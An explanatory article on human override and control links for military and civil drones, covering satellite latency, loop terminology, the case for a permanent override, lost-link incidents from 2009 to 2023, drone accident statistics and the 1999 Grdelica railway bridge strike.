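# Human override and control links for uncrewed aircraft: when a person should be able to intervene

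## What a control link does, and why a human might need one

An uncrewed aircraft, usually called a drone, flies with nobody on board. Some fit in a coat pocket and are used to film weddings. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed US Air Force aircraft, can fly over one continent while its crew is on another. A person can steer a drone remotely or an onboard computer can steer it, but most often they share the work.

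A control link connects a person to the aircraft by radio, satellite or cable. While it works, the person can change what the aircraft is doing, which engineers call override. Abort is a narrower power that only lets the person stop an attack or end the flight. When the link fails, a state called lost link, the aircraft follows instructions stored on board.

The ability to redirect or abort a projectile in flight is fairly new. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that it came only when precision weapons began to carry communications links. Many modern missiles still have no such link. They are one-way weapons, meaning that nobody can recall, redirect or stop them after launch. (Newspapers also use "one-way" in a different sense, for any drone that destroys itself in its attack.) Armies therefore still face the question of whether a person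 should always be able to intervene, and civil aviation authorities face a similar question whenever somebody wants to fly a drone beyond a pilot's reach.

### The link and its delays

A control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns its position, condition and video. If only the uplink fails, the operator can see a mistake but cannot correct it, and if only the downlink fails, the operator can still send commands but no longer receives data from the aircraft.

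Over short distances the two ends talk directly by radio. This is called a line-of-sight link because a hill or the curve of the Earth will block it. The Federation of American Scientists gives a range of about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) for the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor. A radio signal covers that distance in under a thousandth of a second. A cable is just as quick, and some small weapons unreel a wire behind them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists wire-guided munitions among those that an operator guides by hand. A radio jammer can't block a signal sent through a cable, but the weapon can go no further than the cable reaches.

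Beyond the horizon, the signal usually goes by satellite, and the delay starts to matter. A command travels from the ground station through a ground network, up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video makes the same trip in reverse. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one spot on the equator, orbits at about 35,786 kilometres, so light needs 0.24 seconds to go up and down again. Barua's *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM* puts the one-way delay near 0.27 seconds, and Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way for real operations. The video reaches the operator late and the operator's correction then reaches the aircraft late, so the total delay runs from half a second to two seconds.

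*Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a K-State Libraries textbook chapter, quotes a much larger figure from James Poss, a retired US Air Force general. He put the delay on a Predator's controls at five to eight seconds and blamed encryption as well as the satellite relay. The satellite's distance accounts for only half a second of that, so encryption and processing would have to account for nearly all the rest, as they perhaps did on some links. Thirtyacre's range looks safer to use because it rests on an engineering study.

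Satellites in low orbit make the signal's path much shorter. They circle at 500 to 2,000 kilometres, according to Overt Defense's *MQ-9A Performs Ground Breaking Flight Using LEO SATCOM* (2023). At those heights, light takes between 3 and 13 thousandths of a second to travel up and back down. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has flown one on such a link, and its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports a significant cut in delay. The company is describing its own product, but the shorter path supports its claim.

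Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, tested the effect of delay by having 29 fighter pilots each fly twelve dogfights in a simulator while software delayed their control inputs by varying amounts. He scored position from +1 (directly behind the opponent) to −1 (directly in front). In fast engagements, a total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered scores by 0.406 points, which he thinks would probably lose the fight between evenly matched aircraft. At delays of 0.75 seconds and above, the pilots' airspeed swung widely because their throttle commands were also late. A dogfight is an especially demanding test, and delay would affect an aircraft circling slowly over a field far less.

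Satellite delay is a routine problem in landing, so Air Force crews use line-of-sight radio for manual take-offs and landings, as Munguia explains in *SLR*. In the arrangement the Air Force Reserve Command describes, a crew near the runway gets the aircraft into the air, then hands it over by satellite to a crew far away. The Air Force is now moving to automatic take-offs and landings, which the distant crew supervises and can interrupt. As the delay grows, the computer does more of the flying and the person becomes more of a supervisor.

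Supervision carries its own risk. A Reaper's control link sends the positions of the pilot's levers, so when a lost link returns, it sends whatever positions they are in. This contributed to a crash at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The aircraft touched down normally and the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle. Three seconds later the uplink dropped, and the aircraft's stored instructions for a lost link set full power and took it back into the air. Six seconds after lift-off the link returned and control passed automatically to the pilot's station, where the throttle was still at idle. The engine went to idle, and the aircraft stalled and hit the runway. Nobody was hurt, and the loss came to $21.5 million. The investigators blamed both the lost uplink and the crew, who should have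 matched their throttle to the automatic setting or switched off their transmitter.

One remedy is to carry several links at once. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* (2024), a report on a civil trial for the US aviation regulator, describes combining mobile network, direct radio and satellite links in one software-managed system because no single link suits all terrain.

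### Five forms of control

Control links differ in what they let a person do. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sorts weapons into five levels by who picks the target, from a human who deliberates before starting any attack to a program that selects and attacks alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt the same scale. Sorting by what the person can do during the flight is more useful for understanding what can still happen after take-off. From strongest to weakest, the forms of control are continuous piloting, approval of each attack, a veto, an abort command alone, and built-in limits set before launch.

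In a hypothetical flight, a crew sends an armed aircraft at noon to destroy an ammunition truck in a farmyard forty minutes away. At 12:31 a family drives in and parks beside the truck.

Under continuous piloting, an operator steers the aircraft and aims its weapon throughout the flight. The operator can see the car on the video and circle until the family leaves, choose another angle, or bring the aircraft home. This requires a crew's full attention for the whole flight and a link good enough for remote piloting.

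With approval of each attack, the computer flies the route and finds the truck but cannot attack until a person agrees. An operator who sees the car can withhold consent. Sharkey still rejects this arrangement, citing an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which people stop looking for evidence against a machine's answer.

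With a veto, the computer picks the truck, and the attack goes ahead unless someone objects within, say, twenty seconds. An alert operator saves the family, but a distracted one does not, nor does an alert one whose link drops during that time. The important difference between a veto and approval is that when the link fails, a system that needs approval holds its fire and one that allows a veto shoots. Sharkey objects that a veto undermines the presumptions that protect civilians under international humanitarian law, the law that governs how war is fought. His example of a hurried veto is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war and killed three airmen.

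A bare abort command lets the operator end an attack, but not send the aircraft to a different target or make it wait. The operator may have no video, and may learn about the car only because a soldier watching the farm radios in. When the operator sends the command, the aircraft turns away or destroys itself over empty ground, depending on its design.

With built-in limits alone, nobody can intervene at 12:31, and the family's only protection is whatever somebody set before noon. The crew may have confined the aircraft to this farmyard, to the ten minutes after 12:35, to objects shaped like the truck and to a single attack, and fitted a mechanism that disables the weapon afterwards. Those limits will keep it out of the next village, but they will not help with the car unless somebody considered cars when setting them.

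Stronger control is not necessarily safer. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that close control is the wrong model for capable military robots, because it assumes a machine that can do little alone and a human who micromanages it. They propose borrowing from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. On the farmyard flight, safety would then depend on whether the aircraft could recognise the car as a reason to stop. A good human subordinate would, but testing is needed to establish whether a machine would too.

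### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners mostly use fewer terms. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, traces them in *The End of the Loop* to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The loop was the cycle in which a system measures, decides and acts. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch gave three definitions for weapons, and Scharre and Horowitz use much the same ones. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has decided on. With a human on the loop, it picks its own targets while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, it picks its own targets and nobody can halt it. The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons are similar.

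Sources disagree about whether a person who launches a weapon but cannot control it afterward is "in the loop." With the AMRAAM, a missile in service since 1991, a fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile, and fires. The missile flies to a chosen region of sky, switches on its own radar and steers itself into what it finds there. Scharre and Horowitz note that the pilot cannot recall or control such a missile after firing, but they still count the pilot as in the loop because a person chose the target. The Congressional Research Service also treats "fire and forget" missiles in general as having a human in the loop. But DiNapoli reports that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

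Both descriptions are accurate, but they draw the loop in different places, a problem that Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) criticizes. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but out of it if it covers only the interception. DiNapoli makes the same point with the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop for driving but on the loop for keeping a distance.

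A person who is in the loop at launch may have no control a minute later, and the phrase "in the loop" doesn't make this clear. This hardly matters for a missile that hits within seconds. But Scharre and Horowitz write that cruise missiles can take several hours to arrive, and in that time people can gather in a farmyard that was empty at launch.

"On the loop" can mislead in the same way. At least 30 countries have, or are developing, defensive systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisors may be unable to prevent a wrong shot, though they can shut the system down before it fires again. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that being "on the loop" gives anyone the means to pause, question and stop a running machine. DiNapoli would drop the loop terminology altogether, partly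 because the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. Governments still use the phrase, so readers need to know it and to check in each case what the person could see and stop, and until when.

### The argument for a permanent override, and four replies

The case for keeping a working link for the whole flight has four premises.

1. Circumstances change after launch.
2. A person can notice the change and judge what it means.
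3. A link lets that person act on the judgement.
4. It is fair to hold people to answer only for what they could affect.

These reasons are supposed to show that somebody should be able to intervene from launch until landing or impact. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control are close to the first three. He wants a commander to be able to perceive and react to changes since an attack was planned, and to have a means of suspending or aborting it rapidly. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, connects human responsibility with the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force, with the qualification "when appropriate given system design", which leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

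The premises about change, judgement and action concern results. With a link, the family in the farmyard has a better chance of surviving. But the premise about judgement fails if the operator has no video, and the premise about action fails if the command takes longer to arrive than the bomb. The premise about fairness concerns blame, and it is weaker than it looks. An archer cannot recall an arrow, but people still blame an archer who shoots into a crowd, because the archer could have chosen not to shoot. The fairness premise therefore matters only for changes that the person who launched could not reasonably have foreseen. If the family's arrival was such a change and there was no link, then either nobody is to blame for the deaths or the crew is to blame for taking that risk.

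A former US Navy fighter pilot, now a professor of robotics, takes the second view in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argues that for fixed targets, human control matters most at the final approval of the target. Her example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners relied on faulty maps and a review missed the error. Accountability rests quite clearly with the planners, even without a control link to the bomb.

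Four replies to the argument come up again and again.

Terrain, distance and faulty equipment can interrupt a control link. The link was interrupted at Kanoya, where its return did as much damage as its loss. Every aircraft that depends on a person therefore also needs instructions for flying without one, and it may be following them at the worst moment.

An enemy can jam a control link by drowning its signal in noise, or seize it by sending forged commands. The K-State chapter warns that a single forged command could crash an aircraft, hand it to the enemy or turn it on its own side. Forged commands can't affect a weapon that has no receiver.

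Some flights are too short for a person to intervene. The former Navy pilot estimates that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and respond. A satellite link can add up to two seconds more. An aircraft defending against an incoming rocket may have no more time than that.

Operators also make mistakes. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. People were involved at every stage and had radio contact throughout, and one government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

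Whether each of these replies is convincing depends on the particular flight. The first examples are three American military drones whose crews lost control of them between 2009 and 2017.

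## Three American military drones that stopped answering, 2009 to 2017

Crews of large drones plan every flight assuming the control link will drop. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, Cantwell (2021) calls this the first rule of operating any uncrewed aircraft. He is a US Air Force general who has commanded NATO's RQ-4D Phoenix surveillance drone. Once the link is lost, the aircraft does only what it was already programmed to do. On three American flights between 2009 and 2017, either the aircraft did not follow its programmed instructions or the instructions were wrong.

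### The lost-link procedure

The instructions differ between aircraft and between missions. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, a simulation study at a NASA research centre, found no standard procedure in American airspace. Most large drones nevertheless go through roughly these steps:

1. The onboard computer registers that signals from the ground have stopped. Most outages last only a few seconds, so it changes nothing yet. An aircraft with backup links tries those.
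2. The aircraft keeps to its last instruction for a set time. Fern and colleagues took their procedures from sources that included a Reaper flight manual and interviews with pilots, and they modelled waits of one minute and of eight.
3. The aircraft climbs, descends or turns towards a holding area that the crew chose in advance, and circles there in case the link returns. Extra height makes a line-of-sight link easier to restore.
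4. If the link stays dead, the aircraft flies a stored route back to base, where a crew can pick it up by line-of-sight radio.
5. The crew lands it, or crashes it on purpose somewhere empty if a safe landing looks impossible. The Washington Post's *War zones*, a 2014 review of military accident records, counted six occasions between 2006 and 2012 on which pilots with failing engines deliberately flew into a mountain.

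Without a working link, a crew cannot choose where an aircraft crashes, and one that fails to return comes down wherever its fuel runs out.

Each step also depends on settings that go out of date during the flight. In Cantwell's example, a drone with two hours of fuel left has orders to circle for three hours and then go home, so it will circle until the engine stops. A storm may also have moved into the holding area, or an enemy may have set up a missile battery there, so he wants crews to revise the stored plan constantly. The drone also keeps flying during the waiting period. At 110 knots, the speed of the drone in the NASA simulation, it covers 27 kilometres in eight minutes.

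Fern and colleagues tested whether these manoeuvres endanger other traffic by having 12 retired air traffic controllers each manage ten simulated sessions of busy airspace near Los Angeles with a single drone in it. In some sessions the drone lost its link and either turned back after one or eight minutes or held its planned course. The controllers let aircraft get too close to one another about 0.6 times per session on average, and the differences between procedures were not statistically significant. With only 12 controllers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The more serious limitation is that the simulated drone always followed its procedure.

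### The Reaper that flew towards Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009 an armed Reaper was on a combat mission over Afghanistan when its pilot, at a base in the United States, lost the satellite link and tried repeatedly to restore it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the aircraft stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down.

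Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield to stop the Reaper before it reached Tajikistan. The fullest account is *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a New York Times article by Chivers, Gall and colleagues based on classified military reports that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area, and the fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The satellite link then came back, too late to save the aircraft, so the controllers steered it into a remote mountainside at about 5:30 in the morning. The Air Force reported no civilian injuries. Chivers and colleagues put the aircraft's price at $13 million and do not explain why the link returned when it did.

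After losing its link, the Reaper should have circled or turned for home, but it did neither in time. The Register's *Robot Kill-Chopper Goes Rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) mentions the case in passing and says that the aircraft failed to follow its safety protocols. That fits the course it flew, but it doesn't explain whether the software failed or somebody had stored a bad route. Captain Frank Hartnett, an Air Force spokesman, told Harwood (2009), in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, that no earlier Reaper crash had resulted from a loss of control, but he declined to speculate about the cause of this one.

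The Air Force could see where the aircraft was going, it had a fighter within reach, and the ground below was nearly empty. Few other operators would have these advantages. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls this shootdown the first time a human pilot had to bring down an errant drone.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed Navy helicopter weighing a little over 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes). On 2 August 2010 the Navy was testing one at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010) reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter was programmed to fly straight back if this happened, but it flew north-west for 23 miles (37 kilometres) and entered the restricted airspace around the capital.

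Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) puts the time out of control at 20 minutes, while Security Management's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) puts it at roughly 30. Both figures imply a speed the helicopter could easily reach. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from Washington. The operators restored the link by moving to a second ground control station, then landed the helicopter at nearby Webster Field.

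The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register, a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to stop waiting for the link and begin its lost-link return routine, and the software then abandoned the routine. Presumably the program took that single command as a sign that the link was working again. If the link had failed completely, the routine would have started without interruption, and there might have been no trouble.

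A fault like this is hard to find through ordinary flying. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and the Navy says it found the anomaly during this flight. A tester could have triggered it deliberately only by sending a command at a precise moment. The Navy restricted the fleet's operations and wrote a software fix.

Other safeguards did work. The helicopter's transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft to radar operators, broadcast the code for lost communications. Navy controllers kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, informed throughout, so the regulator knew what the aircraft was.

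### The Shadow that reached Colorado

The Army's RQ-7 Shadow is much smaller, at 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) with a 20-foot wingspan, and its crew launches it from a catapult. It has no satellite link, so its ground station can reach it only by line-of-sight radio, up to about 77 miles away. On 31 January 2017 soldiers launched one on a training flight at Fort Huachuca, in southern Arizona, and lost contact almost at once. The Army searched around the base, found nothing, and concluded that the aircraft had probably disintegrated nearby.

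On 9 February a hiker found the Shadow in a tree near Evergreen, west of Denver, with a wing missing. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* reconstructs the route from radar data later supplied by the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer auxiliary of the Air Force. The drone flew east into New Mexico, then made a sharp 90-degree turn north. It disappeared from radar among mountains near the Colorado border after about five hours and ten minutes and roughly 400 miles. Evergreen is another 232 miles from there.

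Those figures give an average speed of 77 miles per hour. At that speed the whole 632 miles would have taken a little over eight hours, and an Army spokesman said the Shadow could fly for nine. It could have reached Colorado without refuelling, particularly with the strong south-westerly winds that day, and it may well have flown until it had almost run out of fuel.

The Shadow's software can return it to its launch point when the link breaks, so either the return failed or it never started. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official for uncrewed systems, told the newspaper that the aircraft probably kept flying in whichever direction it was last pointed. The radar track doesn't fit that very well, because it shows a sharp right-angle turn that something on board probably commanded. The Army was still withholding details, pending its investigation, when Stars and Stripes published its account.

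This aircraft was the least dangerous of the three because it was small and unarmed, but its operators knew the least about it while it was flying. The Air Force knew which border its Reaper was approaching and sent a fighter, while the Army was looking for wreckage in Arizona. Without a link or any idea of the aircraft's position, nobody could have warned people in its path or tried to recover it from somewhere else.

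### How often links fail, and how often that ends in a crash

The Washington Post obtained more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records for its 2014 review. They covered 418 major crashes of American military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A, the military's most severe category, meaning the aircraft was destroyed or the damage came to at least $2 million. No one died in any of them. In more than a quarter of the accidents the newspaper examined, the crew lost the link around the time of the crash.

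The one-in-four figure is the share of crashes that involved a lost link. The share of lost links that end in a crash must be far smaller. Several pilots told investigators that they had grown so used to outages that they didn't worry until one had lasted a few minutes.

The Post's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a lost link ended in a serious accident. From 2009 the Predator had 4.79 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours. If a quarter of those involved a lost link, the rate of such accidents was about 1.2 per 100,000 hours. If, for illustration, a Predator lost its link once in every 100 hours of flying, about one loss in 800 would have ended in a serious accident. The true frequency of outages could be several times higher or lower, which would change the estimate.

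On 21 July 2008, a ground station controlling three Predators over Afghanistan lost power. When the power returned some minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed and their pilots took control again, but the third had disappeared.

A lost link is also not always the cause of a crash, and a better link would not have saved either of the following aircraft. A Predator vanished 20 minutes after it left Kandahar on 20 November 2009, and troops came across the wreck five weeks later, seven miles from the base. A short circuit in an alternator cable had cut all its electrical power, which disabled the link, the transponder and its ability to follow a stored route. Weather can also disable an aircraft and its link. The U.S. Air Force describes a Reaper over Afghanistan that entered a cloud full of lightning, stopped responding to its pilot 11 minutes later and went into a steep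 left turn. It lost the last of its connection four minutes after that.

Some cases remain unexplained. A Predator disappeared in clear weather on 13 May 2009, and the Air Force never found the wreck. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* records that another, carrying a Hellfire missile, vanished in July 2011 after its return link failed. Without that link, a crew has little evidence of what happened next.

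Drones became safer over the period the Post covered. The Predator had 13.7 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours during its first dozen years, nearly three times its later rate. The Reaper's rate over the five years before the review was 3.17, compared with 1.96 for the F-16 fighter. The Army did much worse. Its safety officials reported in June 2013 that its drones had crashed at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft over the previous nine months, and that commanders were failing to report many accidents.

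Progress after that was uneven. Slashdot's *More Air Force Drones Are Crashing Than Ever* quotes a later Post investigation, which counted a record number of major Air Force drone accidents in 2015, driven by sudden electrical failures in the Reaper. Demand for drones was also higher than ever, so the record doesn't prove that accidents had become more likely per hour of flying.

### What goes wrong while the link works

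Most of the accidents in the Post's review happened with no reported link problem. The delay on a satellite link, which worsened the simulated dogfights in Thirtyacre's experiment, is one of several handicaps listed in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006), a study for the FAA. The others include poor video, a narrow field of view and the absence of anything to feel or hear. A Predator pilot's camera covered 30 degrees. In January 2010 a Predator crashed near Kandahar because its pilot did not realise she was flying it upside down.

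The design of the controls could make an override fail even when the signal was perfect. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, reports that a Predator pilot's stick had no effect while the autopilot was on. To switch the autopilot off, the pilot had to work through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average. The aircraft covered about 250 metres in that time at its cruising speed of 70 knots. The satellite delay would have added little to this.

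Other features made mistakes easier. The key sequence that controlled the Predator's lights was almost the same as the one that shut down its engine. One pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. According to the Post, Predator pilots at least five times forgot to switch on the stability system or switched it off by accident, sending the aircraft into a dive.

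In one case, a command meant for one aircraft reached another. An Army crew sent an engine-stop command to a Shadow that had been damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The damaged antenna never received it, and the control station, having received no acknowledgement, kept the command pending. The same crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The station sent the old command to this aircraft, its engine stopped, and it crashed. The crew had skipped part of a checklist, but nothing on their screens clearly showed that the command was still pending.

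Accidents of this sort were not frequent, but Williams found that almost every type of military drone had run into problems when one pilot or control station handed an aircraft over to another. During a July 2004 test of an Altair, a relative of the Reaper, the left-hand console failed, and the aircraft went into its lost-link routine while the crew switched to the right-hand one. When the link came back, the engine shut down, apparently because a fuel switch on the new console was in the wrong position. The aircraft was high enough for the pilot to restart the engine. Williams suggested in 2006 that the receiving station should have to match the sending station's settings before control passes. The same kind of mismatch between the ground controls and the aircraft caused the Kanoya crash in 2023, when the returning link set the throttle of a climbing Reaper to idle.

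His 2004 study sorted accidents by aircraft type. The human column in the table below includes badly designed displays and procedures as well as crew errors.

| Aircraft | Accidents studied | Accidents with a human factor | Most frequent human problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing, 46 cases |
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing, 7 cases |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | No single one |
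| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | Errors of procedure, 6 cases |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | Mission planning, 1 case |

Pilots landed both the Pioneer and the Hunter by eye, standing beside the runway with a handheld controller, and left and right were reversed whenever the aircraft flew towards them. The Shadow avoided this problem by landing itself, but its landing system failed in 6 of the 24 accidents. The Predator percentage is based on only 12 accidents, all of them serious, so it is weak evidence that Predator crews made more mistakes than others.

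Studies of larger samples disagree about the share of accidents that involve human error. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) describes an Air Force study of 221 accidents across all the services between 1994 and 2003, which found human factors in 133 of them, or 60 per cent. The Defense Department had put human error at 17 per cent two years earlier, and other studies had put it between 34 and 51 per cent. Much of this difference probably comes from what each analyst counted as human error, since a confusing menu can be recorded as a design fault or as the pilot's error.

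Software that works as its designers intended can also cause a crash. In November 2000 an early Fire Scout was hovering at 500 feet when its crew told it to land. Ground handlers had damaged its antennas, so its altimeter showed two feet. The helicopter descended two feet, registered a landing and shut off its engine. The crew had a working link and had sent the right command. Lost-link routines have the same weakness because they also rely on the aircraft's own instruments.

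### An override needs a tested fallback

The crews of the Reaper, the Fire Scout and the Shadow could normally override their aircraft, but all of them lost that ability when they needed it. The stored procedure should then have taken over. When it didn't, the outcome depended on whether anyone had another way to intervene. The Air Force had a fighter and the Navy had another control station, but the Army had no other way to intervene.

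Operators brought the Fire Scout home and flew the Reaper into an empty mountainside after regaining their links, so these flights show that a link is useful but cannot be the only safeguard. Anyone who relies on an override has to test what the aircraft does without it, and simply switching off the transmitter is too easy a test. The Fire Scout apparently failed because a command got through at the wrong instant, and at Kanoya the trouble began when the link returned. Testers therefore need to try links that cut in and out, come back late, or work in only one direction. An enemy can produce all of these conditions by jamming the signal.

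Cantwell describes a precaution based on the same reasoning. His RQ-4D flies at about 350 knots, or nearly 11 kilometres a minute, and often has a turning radius of more than five miles. If the main link fails near a border, the aircraft may keep following the pilot's last instruction while it tries its backup links, and could cross into another country. A crew can prevent this by switching off all the backups beforehand, so that the aircraft turns away from the border as soon as the main link fails. The crew then has less chance of regaining control but knows what the aircraft will do.

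Designers rely on human control partly because better fallbacks cost money. Cantwell writes that engineers could build an aircraft that keeps itself inside a border, but that each new sensor or connection costs millions of dollars to add and certify, and that keeping a person in the loop is often cheaper. Frank Pace, an executive at General Atomics, which made the Predator, told the Post that people expected the early Predators to be shot down anyway and saw little point in paying for backup systems. By 2014, 48 per cent of the 269 Predators the Air Force had bought had been in a major accident, though lost links explain only some of those accidents.

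## The Grdelica railway bridge, 1999: a guided bomb and seconds to divert it

At about 11:40 a.m. on 12 April 1999, an American fighter bombed a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia and hit a passenger train crossing it. No account mentions a fault in the link between the aircraft and its bomb. Unlike the crews of the lost drones, this crew had a working connection and live video, but the train came into view only seconds before impact.

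NATO was nearly three weeks into an air campaign against Yugoslavia, begun to stop Serbian attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. A United Nations court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), could try war crimes by any side. In May 1999 its prosecutor, Louise Arbour, set up a committee to advise whether complaints about the bombing justified an investigation. Her successor, Carla Del Ponte, published the committee's conclusions in June 2000 as the *Final Report to the Prosecutor*.

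### Two bombs, one train

The committee describes the weapons as laser-guided, probably by mistake. It also quotes John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, who called the bomb electro-optically guided, meaning it carried a camera. Human Rights Watch's *Incidents Involving Civilian Deaths in Operation Allied Force* identifies it as an AGM-130 launched from an F-15E. According to a New York Times report cited in Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000), satellite signals guide an AGM-130 at first, and a crew member can steer it by video as it nears the target.

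General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, explained the strike at a press conference the next day. The pilot launched the bomb from many miles away and saw the bridge only on a screen about five inches across, where he concentrated on the point he wanted to hit. With "less than a second to go" he noticed a flash of movement, which was the train, but it was too late to "dump the bomb", and the bomb cut the second coach in half.

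The train was probably still well away from the bridge when the aircraft released the bomb. If, for illustration, the bomb covered ten miles (16 kilometres) at 250 metres a second, it flew for a little over a minute. A train doing 60 kilometres an hour travels more than a kilometre in that time.

The bridge was still standing, so the pilot circled back and aimed at the end opposite the one the train had come from. By the time the bomb was close, smoke and cloud covered the bridge and the train had slid forward from the first hit, so the second bomb struck it too. Clark called this an "uncanny accident", but it seems less uncanny given how short the bridge was. The committee estimated its length at 50 metres, and a train of four or five coaches is roughly twice as long, so no aim point on the bridge could have been far from the train.

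The committee counted at least 10 dead and 15 injured, and Amnesty International counted at least 12 dead. Tanjug, the Yugoslav state news agency, reported about 50 dead. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers visited the site that August, put the toll at 20, made up of 12 people it could name (the youngest aged six), five whose remains were unidentified, and three missing. Its figure is the most useful because it comes with a breakdown, although it must be mistaken in placing the attack in the evening.

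### How long the operator had

Clark showed reporters the video of both attacks. In January 2000 a German newspaper, the Frankfurter Rundschau, revealed that the video had run at about three times its true speed. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, the newspaper calculated that 2.3 seconds on NATO's tape represented at least 6.9 seconds of real time. The committee had a technical study by Ekkehard Wenz, a German who questioned the speed of the footage, and concluded that even on his estimate the operator probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react.

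NATO confirmed the error, but officials gave different explanations for it. In CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?*, a Pentagon spokesman attributes it to the normal process of converting cockpit footage, while a NATO officer blames faulty software on the analysts' computers. Jamie Shea, NATO's chief spokesman, told Amnesty International that analysts sped up the tapes to get through each day's volume, and that the press office had failed to slow this one down again. NATO's military headquarters had known about the error since October 1999 but left the fast version on its website. None of this proves that anybody meant to deceive, but the error supported NATO's defence.

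The Pentagon spokesman insisted that nothing important had changed, because the crew could not have diverted the weapon "before the train came into their field of vision". No crew could divert a weapon from a train they had not yet seen, so the relevant question is whether they could have diverted it once the train was visible.

A rough calculation suggests that the bomb could have turned in time if the operator had reacted promptly. Under constant sideways acceleration, the bomb moves sideways by half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time. Suppose the operator needed two seconds to notice the train and decide, leaving five seconds to steer. Shifting the impact by 50 metres would then take an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, about 0.4 times gravity. With one second left, the same shift would take ten times gravity, which is surely beyond a heavy glide bomb. Fifty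 metres is still dangerously close to a large explosion, and a shift of 100 metres in five seconds would take 0.8 times gravity, perhaps near the weapon's limit.

Clark's "less than a second" may still be accurate, because it is measured from when the pilot noticed the train. The train could have been on the screen for several seconds before that while he stared at the bridge.

### When the law requires an attack to stop

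The relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the committee used it as its standard. Amnesty International argues that the protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities bind every state as customary law.

Article 57(2)(a) covers the period before an attack and applies to "those who plan or decide" on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm. They must refrain from any attack likely to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they expect.

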